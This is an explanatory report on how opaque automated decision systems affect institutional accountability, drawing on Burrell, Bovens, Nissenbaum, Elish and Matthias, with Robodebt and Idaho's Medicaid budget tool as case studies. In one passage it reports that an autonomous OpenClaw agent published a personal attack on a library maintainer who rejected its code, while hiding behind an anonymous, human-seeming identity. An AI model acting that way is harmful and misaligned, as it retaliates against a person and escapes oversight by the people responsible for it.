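# How opaque automated decisions affect institutional accountability and human judgement

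## What makes an automated decision opaque, and what does accountability require?

An automated decision is one that software makes, or helps a person make, about a person or a case. Lenders use such software to accept or refuse applicants, health insurers to work out how much care they will pay for, tax offices to choose whom to inspect, and armed forces to pick out possible targets. The people affected often cannot find out how the institution reached its decision, and sometimes the staff who act on it cannot either. Researchers call this opacity. A decision is opaque to anyone who has reason to know how the institution reached it but cannot find out. A loan model may therefore be clear enough to the engineer who built it but opaque to the applicant.

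### From full automation to decision support

An algorithm is a set of rules that a computer or a person carries out in sequence. Busuioc (2020), in *Accountable Artificial Intelligence*, counts any use of algorithms to replace or assist human analysis as algorithmic decision-making. Some of these decisions are fully automated, as when an online lender's software rejects an application that no employee ever sees. Others involve decision-support systems, which recommend or rank while a person formally decides, as when a judge reads a defendant's risk score before passing sentence. Many arrangements fall in between, such as a clerk who looks only at the applications that the software flags. The institution chooses how much to automate, and de Laat argued in *Algorithmic Decision-Making Based on Machine Learning from Big Data* (2017) that it should be ready to justify that choice as well as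 the model.

According to Busuioc, algorithms in the public sector mostly inform officials and seldom decide alone. To understand such a decision, one has to know both how the software produced its output and what the official did with it. The official's role also matters legally, because the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing. Busuioc pointed out that most high-stakes public decisions fall outside that protection because a human is involved at some point.

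### Written rules and learned models

The textbook chapter *When is automated decision making legitimate?* separates three forms of automation because they go wrong in different ways. Software can carry out rules that people have already written, as many benefits agencies' systems do. It can imitate judgements that people used to make informally, as essay-marking programs do. Or it can derive new rules from records of past events.

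When a lender writes a rule to refuse anyone who has missed two payments in the past year, somebody chooses the number two and could in principle defend it. To build a learned model, the lender instead supplies records of past borrowers, each marked "repaid" or "defaulted", and software searches them for patterns that separate the two groups.

A decision tree, one of the simplest learned models, shows how this works. The software looks for the yes-or-no question that best separates borrowers who repaid from those who defaulted. Entropy, a common measure of how mixed a group is, equals −p log₂ p − (1−p) log₂ (1−p), where p is the share who defaulted. If 50 of 100 borrowers defaulted, the entropy is 1, the highest possible value. Suppose that 50 of the 100 missed a payment in the previous year, and that 40 of those defaulted, compared with 10 of the other 50. Splitting the borrowers by missed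 payments gives two groups, each with an entropy of about 0.72, so the question reduces entropy by about 0.28. The software computes this reduction for every available question, keeps the best one, and repeats the search within each group. It stops when everyone in each group has the same outcome, or earlier, when further questions no longer improve predictions on records that the developers held back. The software derived the order of the questions from the data, so nobody at the lender decided that missed payments should come before income.

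An automated system can be clear or obscure whether its rules are written by hand or learned from data. Anyone can follow a single learned decision tree from top to bottom. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) calls models of this sort "glass-box" systems, and gives the example of a tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, that scores families from 1 to 20 for the risk of child abuse or neglect. The tool uses logistic regression, which gives each variable a weight that auditors can read. Hand-written systems can run to thousands of intersecting rules, too many for any official to hold in mind. Even a short rule can have effects that its wording does not reveal. For example, a rule that denies a benefit after six continuous months of unemployment may also deny it to women on maternity leave.

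### Burrell's three sources of opacity

The sociologist Jenna Burrell's 2016 article *How the machine 'thinks'* traced the opacity of algorithms to three sources. *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* (2018) lists them as deliberate secrecy by a company or state, technical illiteracy (reading code is a specialist skill), and a mismatch between mathematical optimisation over very many variables and the scale on which people reason. A single decision, such as the refusal of a loan, can involve all three.

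Suppose a bank buys its lending model from a vendor. The vendor grew each of the model's 400 decision trees on a different random sample of past borrowers, and the model returns the majority result. For one applicant, 231 trees output refusal and 169 output approval, so the bank turns her down and she asks it why.

The bank replies that the scoring method is a trade secret. This is the deliberate secrecy Burrell describes. It may conceal something discreditable, but companies also keep their methods secret to protect their advantage over competitors and to prevent what de Laat discusses as "gaming". Borrowers who learn that using credit cards counts against them may get rid of their cards, and the model then predicts less well. Busuioc notes that vendors often withhold a system's workings from the public bodies that buy it, and the bank's staff may likewise know too little to answer the applicant.

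Suppose a court orders full disclosure. The applicant receives a large file of code and numbers that she cannot read, and the loan officer probably cannot either. This problem, technical illiteracy, has fairly ordinary remedies. *The Tyranny of Data?* (2016) names two: better education and independent experts who advise the people affected.

A statistician hired by the applicant can read any one of the trees in a minute. But if each tree applies ten tests to an application, hers went through 4,000, and a short employment record may have counted against her in one tree and made no difference in the next. All the trees count equally. De Laat explains that once a model adds up or polls hundreds of trees, it is no longer straightforward to say which factors contributed most to a result. The vendor combined many trees because together they predict better than a single tree would. Each tree picks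 up accidents of its own sample, and taking the majority cancels many of them out. Neural networks, which pass data through successive layers of weighted connections, are even harder to read. Busuioc describes networks with millions of weights, whose intermediate features may correspond to nothing that a person would recognise or have a word for.

The statistician can still raise the applicant's income in the file, run the model again and see whether the majority changes. The report later covers whether such tests, or post-hoc explanations (accounts of an output that a separate method produces afterwards), are good enough to support a challenge. It also covers the case for interpretable models, which a person can follow from input to output.

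Burrell's list supports a simpler distinction between institutional secrecy and technical opacity. Institutional secrecy exists because the institution or its vendor withholds information. Technical opacity remains even with full access, because the model is too complex for a person to follow. Busuioc draws much the same distinction between "proprietary" and "technical" black boxes, as does *Deep opacity and AI* (2025) between a "shallow" opacity that comes from power structures and a "standard" opacity that comes from the method of processing.

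Technical illiteracy fits this division awkwardly because it depends on the reader. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) objects that "illiteracy" is too narrow a word for the human limits involved, because people who could understand a machine in principle may be unable to do so in practice when it has too many connections. That seems right, and it suggests a rough test in which a competent expert gets complete access and reasonable time. If the expert still cannot understand the decision, the obstacle was technical; otherwise it was secrecy or a lack of skill. Outsiders can rarely run this test, however, because secrecy also hides whether the method is technically opaque. An applicant who is told only that the method is confidential cannot tell whether it uses one decision tree or 400.

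### What accountability requires

The word "accountability" is popular with politicians and companies, and has become vague as a result. Mark Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), compared it to "a dustbin filled with good intentions". He defined it more narrowly as a relationship between an actor and a forum, in which the actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

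The definition describes a sequence. The bank first tells a regulator what it did and why. The regulator then questions whether the account is adequate or the conduct legitimate. It passes judgement, and consequences may follow, from a fine to a ruined reputation. The forum, here the regulator, can also be a court, a parliament, an auditor or a journalist, and it need not be the actor's superior. Bovens requires only that consequences be possible, because that possibility distinguishes being held to account from volunteering information. He avoids the word "sanctions" because ombudsmen in many countries cannot impose any but still obtain redress for people. Transparency alone does not meet the definition, because an agency can publish every document it owns without anybody in particular examining them.

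When software takes part in a decision, the actor is still the institution and the people in it. Busuioc is firm that responsibility lies with those who build, buy and use the system. Opacity can interrupt the accountability sequence, and each of Burrell's sources of opacity tends to interrupt it at a different place.

Secrecy about how a tool works prevents institutions from accounting for the decisions they make with it. The standard example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court could not verify the tool's method, but it could still regulate how courts used the scores. It allowed judges to consider them, required written warnings, and prohibited judges from letting a score determine the sentence. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, argues that any reviewer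 with statistical training could assess COMPAS if given access, so the barrier is legal and disclosure would remove it. He rates accountability in algorithmic sentencing as "strained", which is his own judgement and one he offers for others to check.

A forum that lacks technical skill may not know what to ask, even if the bank hands over everything. Busuioc doubts that judges who receive a risk score can assess the assumptions and data behind it, and she expects users in that position to take scores at face value. A forum can address this by employing its own experts, at some expense.

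Even when a model is complex, the bank can supply the training records, the error rates and all 400 trees. But it cannot easily turn that information into a reason for refusing this applicant, and without a reason the regulator has little to question. De Laat concludes that accountability for the most complex models shrinks to a technical exercise about accuracy, which is true of the single case but less obviously true of the bank's conduct as a whole. The bank chose to buy the model, chose the data and chose how many votes should mean refusal, and a regulator can demand a justification for each of those choices however complex the trees are.

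None of the three directly prevents consequences. A court can fine a lender whose model nobody understands. Opacity affects this last step through the earlier ones, by leaving the forum without a finding to act on. Even then, outsiders can sometimes reach a finding by studying a system's results. Journalists at ProPublica never saw the COMPAS source code, but they compared its scores with defendants' later records and reported that the tool wrongly marked Black defendants as high-risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. The company had to respond, and it disputed the finding by appealing to a different standard of fairness.

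### Contestation and human judgement

Contestation means challenging a particular decision, through complaint, appeal, litigation or public protest. It overlaps with accountability, but each can occur without the other. An auditor can hold a bank to account when no applicant has complained, and a bank that receives a complaint may have no duty to answer it. To contest a decision well, a person needs some idea of what went wrong and someone to tell. *When is automated decision making legitimate?* gives the example of a borrower who knows her credit file contains an error. She can point it out to a loan officer, but an automated application may offer no place to do so. The writer Dan Davies uses the term "accountability sink" for an arrangement that stops such complaints from reaching anyone who can change the decision.

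A person who exercises judgement, like the loan officer in this example, can weigh a fact that the rule omits, make an exception where the rule would defeat its own purpose, and take responsibility for the result, so that someone identifiable has to answer for it. The same chapter describes an automated assessment for state-provided care that had a field for foot problems. The assessor recorded none, because the person was an amputee. The assessor was present and knew about the amputation, but the assessment left no room for judgement.

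Human officials are inconsistent and sometimes prejudiced, and institutions adopted formal rules partly to restrain them. Software applies a rule the same way every time, which removes one kind of arbitrariness but does not make the rule a good one. Individual minds are opaque too, as defenders of automation sometimes point out, but banks and agencies do not usually let one person decide alone. They require reasons, keep records and hear appeals. The legal scholar Katherine Strandburg has argued that they require reasons precisely because human decision-makers are inscrutable and prone to error.

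Critics of opaque systems make two claims that need separate evidence. The first is that opacity reduces scrutiny, so an institution using a system nobody can inspect faces fewer questions, milder judgements or lighter consequences than if its staff had made the same decisions. A fair test of this claim compares such institutions with human ones as they actually operate, including their secrecy. The second claim is that opacity lets institutions do without human judgement, so that even when a person signs the form, nobody considers facts the system left out, makes exceptions or takes responsibility for the result. Either claim could be true without the other. For example, a bank might face intense scrutiny over a model its staff never overrule, while a hospital might face none even though its doctors overrule their software every day.

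## How can an opaque system protect the institution that uses it?

Opacity protects a bank when it lets the bank avoid answering a complaint about a loan decision. Most of the ways this can happen are older than machine learning. In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum warned, in *Accountability in a Computerized Society*, that institutions were handing important tasks to computers without anyone taking on the duty to answer for mistakes. She described four barriers to accountability: many hands, bugs, the computer as scapegoat, and ownership without liability. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper et al., 2022), which Nissenbaum co-wrote, applied the same four barriers to machine learning.

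### Nissenbaum's four barriers

The problem of many hands arises when so many people contributed to a harm that outsiders cannot tell whose fault it was. For example, a bank may blame its vendor for a wrongful refusal, and the vendor may blame the company that supplied the data. Nissenbaum found the problem at four levels: companies often develop software without putting anyone in charge of all the decisions, separate teams write separate parts, the finished program depends on other programs, and the fault may lie in the hardware. Machine learning adds more stages. According to Cooper and colleagues, one group may frame the task and pick the data, and another may choose the type of model. Developers then train many versions and keep the one that scores best on their chosen measure, and another group monitors the model in use. The model may also be built on a general-purpose model that a different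 company trained. A biased result could come from one stage or build up over several.

Cooper and colleagues regard tracing such harms as a solvable technical problem. Good records of each person's decisions would help a great deal, so involving many people protects a bank mainly when nobody kept such records or outsiders cannot see them.

A developer can deflect blame for a harm by calling it a bug, because all large programs contain errors. For example, a hospital's software supplier might call a missed tumour a glitch. If people accept that some errors are inevitable and that this was one of them, they conclude that nobody did anything wrong and the patient was unlucky. A standard case is the Therac-25, a radiation-therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. Ethics Unwrapped's *Therac-25*, a University of Texas teaching case, attributes the accidents largely to the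 machine's overall design rather than a specific coding error, and rejects the excuse that computers always have programming problems.

That excuse is more plausible for machine learning than it was for the software of 1996. A learned model relies on statistical patterns, so it will get some cases wrong even if everyone did their work well. But a particular error may still have been avoidable. The developers may have assumed a pattern that did not exist, or the hospital's patients may differ from the people in the training records. Outsiders who cannot inspect the model cannot tell an unavoidable error from a careless one. Cooper and colleagues add that once programmers have better tools for finding some kind of error, leaving it in becomes negligent.

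A bank clerk uses the computer as a scapegoat when he tells an applicant that "the system" refused her. Computers now do work that people in responsible positions used to do, so the computer is the most immediate cause of the refusal. People who have found one cause tend to stop looking for others. Nissenbaum compared this to blaming a shooting on the bullet, which helped cause the harm but had no intentions. Whether the public blames institutions less when a machine decides is a question to test by experiment.

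Cooper and colleagues describe a more refined version of the same tactic. Suppose a system detects skin cancer with 94 per cent accuracy. A clinic that examines 1,000 patients should then expect about 60 wrong results. When one of those 60 patients complains, the developers can reply that the system performed as promised. This reply treats the 6 per cent error rate as a fixed property of the system, although people decided that 94 per cent accuracy was good enough. If the patient refuses to accept an average as an answer about her own case, the developers can call her wrong result a bug. If she rejects that too, they can go back to the average.

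Cooper and colleagues also accuse the maker of COMPAS, then called Northpointe, of scapegoating, because its reply to ProPublica blamed a conflict between mathematical definitions of fairness. That seems slightly harsh, since the conflict is real and a company may fairly point to it. But Northpointe still chose which definition to use in defending its tool, and it could have justified that choice.

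Contracts and the law can let a vendor own a model without being liable for the damage it does. For example, the vendor can collect licence fees while its terms of service disclaim that liability. Nissenbaum observed that the software industry was strengthening its property rights while avoiding liability, and Cooper and colleagues found both trends continuing. They noted that vendors also cite trade secrets to keep independent auditors out. A disclaimer can protect the vendor even when everybody knows who made the mistake, so this barrier to accountability does not depend on opacity, although secrecy reinforces it.

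Cooper and colleagues recommend strict liability for harms that many people contribute to. Under this rule, the company best placed to prevent a harm pays for it whether or not anyone proves fault. The injured person doesn't have to work out which team made the error. She may still not learn what happened, since the company can pay compensation without explaining the error.

The four barriers are a conceptual scheme. Cooper and colleagues illustrate them with real and hypothetical cases but do not measure how often the barriers let institutions escape accountability. They also deny that the barriers are built into software. An excuse stops working when enough people in the field refuse to accept it. For example, computer scientists could have dismissed discrimination by models as a bug or as an intrinsic feature of machine learning, but many instead developed training methods to correct for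 biased data.

### Accountability sinks

An accountability sink protects an institution by blocking complaints. In *The Unaccountability Machine* (2024), Davies describes organisations that delegate decisions to a complex rule book or a set of standard procedures, so that nobody can identify the source of a mistake. According to Davies, as quoted in Working Library's reading note on the book, *Accountability sinks*, a sink "has to break a link" so that feedback from the person affected cannot change how the system operates.

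In the reading note's example, an executive at a hotel company cuts the cleaning staff to improve the accounts. Later a guest arrives to find that her room is not ready. The clerk can offer her a voucher but cannot say when the room will be free. The guest knows roughly what went wrong and can complain to the clerk, but the complaint changes nothing because neither of them has any way to tell the executive what the cut has done.

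We can use Davies's condition to check whether a particular institution has a sink. The bank with 400 decision trees has no sink, however hard the trees are to read, if it records every complaint, sends it to the team that maintains the model, and corrects the decision when the applicant is right. Another bank might refuse anyone who has missed two payments and print that rule on its website, but it still has a sink if its staff have no power to make exceptions or report bad results. The broken link is what protects the bank. Opacity makes a sink easier to build, because an applicant who does not know why the bank refused her has little to put in a complaint.

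Davies also proposes a "fundamental law of accountability", under which people can be accountable for a decision exactly to the extent that they can change it. This explains why shouting at the hotel clerk is unfair as well as useless. But the law, applied strictly to the refusal of a loan, would also excuse a manager who installed software that she cannot overrule. It gives a better answer when it is also applied to her decision to install the software, which she could have made differently.

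An accountability sink can also form when nobody seems to have made the decision. Davies's example is Fox News, which repeatedly broadcast false stories about the voting-machine company Dominion. No one at the network appears to have explicitly decided to lie. Staff understood that audience figures came first, and the later decisions followed from that. Similarly, a lender that tells its developers only to minimise defaults could end up with a policy towards some group of borrowers that no employee explicitly chose.

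According to the reading note, AI offers an expanded version of something corporations and governments already did well. An ordinary bank with a call centre may have an accountability sink.

### Claims that the system is objective

An institution can also discourage questions by describing its software as neutral. In *Artificial intelligence and rationalized unaccountability* (2020), Vesa and Tienari define the term as an ideological state in which organisations exert power and control through algorithms. They regard it as a populism of elites, built around programs with a radical promise to change organisations. *No One to Blame* (Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues, 2026) explains the idea more practically, as organisations shielding themselves from consequences by presenting AI as objective and independent of human influence.

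An opaque system can protect an institution by changing what a critic has to dispute. A borrower who thinks a loan officer treated her unfairly can question the officer's motives, attention or knowledge of her case. If the bank persuades her that the model has no motives and treats everyone alike, she seems to have nobody to accuse. The bank's explanation leaves out the people who chose the data, the target and the cut-off, although *Transparent to whom? (2019)* points out that the creators of algorithms may make arbitrary decisions at every stage of handling data.

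Vendors sometimes sell software as a cure for human error. The Blog of the APA (2023), published by the American Philosophical Association, calls that claim "often, to be blunt, a lie", because many systems learn from records of past human decisions and reproduce the prejudices in them.

It is unclear how common the ideology is. Vesa and Tienari's essay sets out premises for critical scholars and does not survey what managers say. Nguyen and colleagues looked for a related theme, in which people describe AI as inevitable, too complex to govern or beyond human control. They coded 27 passages on it in academic papers but only four in interviews with AI professionals. They suggest that practitioners either do not recognise such talk or take it for granted. Scholars may also overestimate how common it is.

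### Moral crumple zones

Sometimes an institution benefits because the wrong person takes the blame. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares the human operator of an automated system to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. When the system fails, the nearest human operator takes the blame despite having had little control over what it did, and this protects the system.

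Her main example is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. Maintenance workers clearing a clogged pipe accidentally stopped the flow of water that carried heat away from the reactor. The reactor shut down automatically, as designed. Then a relief valve opened and jammed, and cooling water drained out through it. Backup pipes could not replace the water because someone had left a valve closed after a routine test two days earlier. No indicator in the control room was linked to that valve.

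The operators also could not see the level of the cooling water directly. They had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full throughout. They believed there was too much water, so they switched off the remaining pumps, and more than a third of the uranium core melted.

Two weeks later the *Los Angeles Times* ran the headline "Nuclear Accident Blamed Primarily on Human Error". A presidential commission found systemic problems at the plant but still wrote that, without human failures, the accident would have been a minor incident. Elish accepts that the operators made mistakes but objects to treating those mistakes in isolation from the control room's designers, from managers who had left a troublesome pipe in service for weeks, and from regulators who paid little attention to valve maintenance. The plant's opacity led the operators into the error and also hid the reasons for it from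 the people who judged them.

Elish sees the same pattern in the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447 and in accidents involving self-driving cars. Cooper and colleagues make a similar point about Tesla drivers, who have taken the blame for crashes involving Autopilot. A bank could create a moral crumple zone less visibly by having a loan officer sign each refusal. If a regulator later finds the refusals unlawful, the bank can discipline the officer and keep using the model.

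Elish chose these well-known accidents to explain a concept, so they cannot show how often operators take the blame for automated systems. They also don't show that anyone planned to shift the blame. Elish writes that the operator may come to absorb it "accidentally or intentionally", and at Three Mile Island much of the blame came from newspapers that needed a short explanation.

### The responsibility gap

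The operators Elish describes take blame that belongs partly to other people. Some philosophers have gone further, arguing that there may be nobody who deserves the blame. *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) makes this argument about machines that learn. John Danaher of the University of Galway called the paper "an obscure article in an obscure journal", but researchers were actively debating it as ChatGPT and similar tools spread (The Irish Times, 2023).

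The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People are responsible for an outcome only if they had enough control over it. They must have known the relevant facts and been free to choose among alternatives.
2. The operator of an ordinary machine has that control while the machine works as its manual describes. If it does not work that way, the fault lies with the manufacturer.
3. A learning machine can change its own rules while in use, so neither the operator nor the manufacturer can predict everything it will do.
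4. For some of its actions, therefore, neither of them has enough control, and nor does anybody else.
5. Nobody can justly bear responsibility for those actions.

Matthias imagines an office lift that learns from the building's traffic. It leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and she misses an important meeting. The manufacturer might be able to prove that the lift will eventually minimise average waiting time, but it could not have predicted this delay. The lift learns by trial and error, so it cannot work without making errors.

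Robert Sparrow made a similar argument about autonomous weapons in "Killer Robots" (2007). If such a weapon commits a war crime, he argued, it may be unfair to hold either the programmer or the commanding officer responsible, and pointless to punish the machine. Matthias thought that giving up learning machines was unrealistic, so society would have to live with the gap or find new concepts of responsibility. Sparrow, by contrast, concluded that armies should not use such weapons, because a just war requires that someone be responsible for the deaths in it.

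Critics reply that whoever chooses to use the machine is responsible for that choice. The owner of the office tower could not foresee the executive's half-hour wait, but he installed the learning lift knowing that it would sometimes behave unpredictably. An article on AIhub similarly argues that explaining a failure by a system's "autonomous nature" draws attention away from the human decisions in its training, permissions and deployment. One professional interviewed by Nguyen and colleagues compared AI to a dog, since a person who is bitten sues the owner.

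Matthias anticipated part of this reply in a footnote, where he allowed that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without properly advertising their dangers, but called that "a different point". He is right that responsibility for deciding to install a lift differs from responsibility for one missed meeting. The dispute is over how much responsibility for the decision carries over to the missed meeting.

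Anyone who defends the responsibility gap must assume that a person who foresaw errors in general bears little or no blame for a particular error she could not have foreseen. They must also assume that she had no reasonable alternative, such as using a more predictable machine or having a person check the results, because otherwise she would be at fault for not choosing it. Matthias's example meets this second condition. His program diagnoses lung cancer in rural areas that have no experienced pathologist, so requiring an expert to check each result would defeat its purpose.

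Matthias's critics have to assume that foreseeing a kind of harm is enough to make someone responsible for it, and that the people who deployed the system had a real choice. Their reply is weaker when the choice was good. Suppose a rural clinic adopts the cancer program because the alternative is no diagnosis, explains the risk of false alarms to its patients, and then gives a healthy man a false alarm. The clinic is responsible for choosing the program, but it is hard to say that it deserves blame for anything. Matthias seems right about cases like this.

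Matthias's arguments offer little help to a bank, however. A bank can usually choose among several models or employ loan officers. The model with 400 trees does not change its rules in use, so the bank can test it before lending any money and see how often it is wrong. A regulator can also hold the bank to account, in Bovens's sense, whether or not anyone was at fault, because a person can owe an explanation without deserving blame. Matthias largely treats moral and legal responsibility together, so he says that manufacturers cannot be liable for what they could not predict, but strict liability makes them liable for it.

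### Can an arrangement make accountability unachievable?

Nguyen and colleagues argue that earlier writers were too optimistic in thinking that better standards and audits could fix failures of accountability. They claim that in some arrangements of people, systems and institutions, accountability is unachievable "regardless of effort", and they call this constitutive AI unaccountability. In their view, being accountable is a status that an institution confers, like being a company director. Only an actor capable of meeting Bovens's definition can hold that status, and in these arrangements there is no such actor.

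They searched an academic database for papers on AI or algorithms that contained a word beginning with "unaccountab". They screened the 472 results, followed up citations, and selected 15 papers. They then reanalysed 27 interviews with AI professionals that they had collected for a broader project. They sorted 315 passages from the papers and 248 from the interviews into nine categories containing 20 themes. The categories include the diffusion of responsibility across organisations, unclear regulation, the difficulty of understanding a system, and the pursuit of profit. They also found eight relationships in which one category produces or strengthens another. For example, commercial secrecy makes systems harder to understand.

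To illustrate the scheme, Nguyen and colleagues turned the 20 themes into questions and applied them to OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that carries out long tasks with little supervision. An OpenClaw agent had published a personal attack on a volunteer who maintained a widely used programming library, after he rejected its code. The agent had a human-seeming identity on several websites, and for more than a week nobody could identify the person running it. Nguyen and colleagues found 17 of the 20 themes in the case. Although OpenClaw's code is public, anonymity protected the agent's operator, and a licence disclaimed liability for everyone involved.

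A study of this design can show that experts describe a problem and how they think it works, but not how often it occurs. Nguyen and colleagues say that their passage counts indicate "empirical grounding rather than prevalence". The search term also favoured papers already concerned with unaccountability. A paper about a regulator who successfully questioned a bank over its model would probably not have used the word. One researcher coded all the interviews, although the others reviewed the codes in regular meetings. Nguyen and colleagues caution that their results may not generalise to healthcare or criminal justice, and that OpenClaw's unusual autonomy may explain some of its 17 conditions.

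Nguyen and colleagues claim that no effort can achieve accountability while an arrangement persists, but they accept that changing the arrangement often can. They place the conditions on a continuum, at one end of which an organisation can solve the problem by stating clearly who is responsible for what. Most conditions lie in the middle and require harder changes, such as new liability rules, which the people who profit from the present arrangement will resist.

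Accountability becomes impossible in principle only in the most extreme cases, because an AI system cannot feel punishment or remorse. Even then, lawmakers can make people liable for what the system does. Nguyen and colleagues describe this as relocating accountability rather than restoring it, but a woman whose bank has refused her a loan wants the bank to answer for the decision. She isn't asking the model to feel remorse, and nothing about the model prevents a court from making the bank answer. The OpenClaw case gives good support to the more modest conclusion that some arrangements leave nobody to answer until someone changes them.

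### Seeking opacity and benefiting from it

None of these mechanisms requires bad intent. Cooper and colleagues write that directing blame away from people can be "strategic or inadvertent", and Nguyen and colleagues distinguish deliberate failures of accountability from those that happen unconsciously or by default. A bank seeks opacity if it chooses an opaque system at least partly to avoid questions. It only benefits from opacity if it chose the system for another reason, such as accuracy or price, and avoids questions as a side effect. The test is whether the bank would have made the same choice if opacity had offered no protection.

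An institution that deliberately keeps a system secret may be protecting it from competitors rather than avoiding accountability. Telling these motives apart requires evidence of what institutions chose when they had a more transparent option.

Purchasing records may help show whether the bank chose an opaque model to protect itself. If the bank turned down a model that its staff could follow, offered with the same accuracy and at the same price, it would need some other reason for its choice. It might have one, such as the simpler model not working with its existing software. Internal messages would be better evidence, especially if they showed managers discussing how to avoid questions. But such messages mostly emerge through lawsuits and leaks, so they reveal more about institutions that somebody already suspected than about the rest.

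Researchers could also study what happens when the protection disappears. If a new law made lenders strictly liable for wrongful refusals, those that valued a complex model for its accuracy would have a reason to keep it and test it more carefully, while those that valued it for the protection would have less reason to keep it. Comparing lenders under the new law with similar lenders elsewhere would help to distinguish these motives, if the researchers also knew how accurate the models were and the cost of complying.

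An institution's response to complaints also helps show whether it wants this protection. A bank may install a model without noticing that applicants now have nobody to contact. If staff then report that wrongful refusals are going uncorrected and the bank still does nothing for years, ignorance no longer explains why the problem persists. A regulator may only need to advise a bank that had overlooked the problem, but it will probably have to compel a bank that wants the protection to give it up.

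## Does the opacity come from the model or from the institution?

Foryciarz, Leufer and Szymielewicz (2020) think that a model's complexity is frequently not the reason an institution cannot explain its automated decisions, although writers on the subject often assume it is. They point out that many of the systems the public has criticised for bias use decision trees, linear regression or other methods that a person can follow. Journalists who call every system a black box therefore give the designers of simple ones an excuse for secrecy. Courts and official inquiries have examined several public-sector systems in enough detail to test whether complexity was the reason.

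### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme used no machine learning. The Department of Human Services ran it from 2015 to 2019 to recover welfare payments from people it suspected of under-reporting their wages. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), the software spread a person's annual income from tax records equally over the year's 26 fortnights and compared the average with the income the person had reported for each fortnight on benefits. If the average was higher, the department invited the person to prove that they had not under-reported, and demanded money back if they could not.

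Suppose a woman earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then spends 13 fortnights out of work, claiming benefits and truthfully reporting no income. The software spreads her $26,000 evenly over the year, at $1,000 a fortnight. It therefore counts $1,000 as undeclared income in each of the 13 fortnights she was out of work, or $13,000 in all. Her higher earnings in the other half of the year do not offset the error, because she claimed no benefits then. Anyone who knows the method can find the mistake with simple arithmetic.

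Officials mainly concealed the scheme's legal position. In November 2014 lawyers advised the Department of Social Services that averaging "did not accord with legislation", according to the journal LSJ. A royal commission later found that the proposal put to a cabinet committee in March 2015 mentioned neither the averaging nor the legal problem. By the end of 2016 the public was complaining loudly, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman opened an investigation. The commission found that officials gave the Ombudsman the 2014 advice but withheld the instructions on which the lawyers had based it, and falsely claimed that the departments had since revised the proposal. In April 2017 the Ombudsman concluded that the scheme complied with the law, and it continued for more than two years.

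An ombudsman is the kind of forum that Bovens's definition of accountability requires, but this one received a false answer to a suitable question. Individual challenges did not stop the scheme either. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that tribunal members rejected income averaging in numerous cases while the department kept using it. A person could win an appeal without changing anything for the next person, which is close to what Davies means by an accountability sink.

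Under Robodebt, the government wrongly recovered more than $750 million from 381,000 people, The New Daily (2023) reported. The Federal Court ruled the scheme unlawful in 2019, and the government agreed to a $1.2 billion settlement the following year. In her preface, which the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reproduces, the royal commissioner wrote of "dishonesty and collusion" to hide the scheme's lack of legal foundation. She also called the removal of the human element a key factor in the harm, according to IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*. Automation can evidently do damage on this scale without technical opacity, because it lets a department apply a bad rule to hundreds of thousands of people before anyone looks at a file.

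Few individuals were held accountable for Robodebt. The royal commission referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, which reported in March 2026 that two of them had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell, a general manager at the Department of Human Services, had intentionally misled officials preparing the cabinet submission, and Serena Wilson had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. The anti-corruption commission found no corrupt conduct by the other four. It referred nobody for prosecution because key statements the two had made to its investigators were inadmissible in criminal courts and the remaining evidence was too weak.

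### Disability-care budgets in Idaho and Arkansas

In Idaho, the state concealed part of the calculation itself. Its Medicaid programme, which provides public health coverage, sets a yearly care budget for each of about 3,600 adults with developmental disabilities who live at home or in the community. An assessor interviews each person and fills in a form, and a spreadsheet calculates the budget from the answers. The US District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2016) shows the calculation for one woman. The spreadsheet started at $24,476.75, subtracted $3,190.68 for her age, added $8,881.87 for her living situation, and continued in this way through the rest of the form.

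The state cut many people's budgets in 2011 and sent them notices that did not explain why. A lawyer for the recipients told the ACLU, a civil-liberties organisation, that the state refused to say how it had calculated the dollar amounts, claiming that the method was a trade secret. The recipients sued, and the court quickly ordered disclosure.

Once the recipients' lawyers could examine the tool, they found that it was simple and bad. The department had started with 3,512 records but built the tool from only 733, after discarding the rest because of errors and gaps. One discarded record gave a participant a budget of $24 million. The department's own staff estimated that the tool gave inadequate budgets to between 10 and 15 per cent of participants. They knew that it needed recalibrating every year but had not recalibrated it, and they had never checked how many people received too little.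 A programme manager testified that lawyers had advised the department to stop testing during the lawsuit.

The state once let staff review budgets by hand, and they increased 62 per cent of the budgets they reviewed. That figure probably overstates the tool's general error rate, since people with the worst budgets had the most reason to ask for a review. But when the state abolished these reviews, it lost its best evidence about the tool's mistakes.

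Idaho also withheld a scoring booklet that assessors used to rate people's abilities and behaviour. A few points could change a budget by thousands of dollars. The department let participants see the questions and answers but not copy them, and hearing officers refused to order it to produce the booklet at appeals. The judge weighed the participants' interest in their benefits and the risk of error against the burden of disclosure. He ruled that the ban violated the constitutional right to due process, and ordered the state to let participants show the disputed pages to a hearing officer.

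The human part of the process was no easier to understand than the software. A manager could raise a budget only if a person's "health and safety" required it, but neither the legislature nor the department had defined the phrase. She used her own judgement, and the department told unsuccessful participants that they had lost but not why. The court ordered the department to write down the standard and give reasons.

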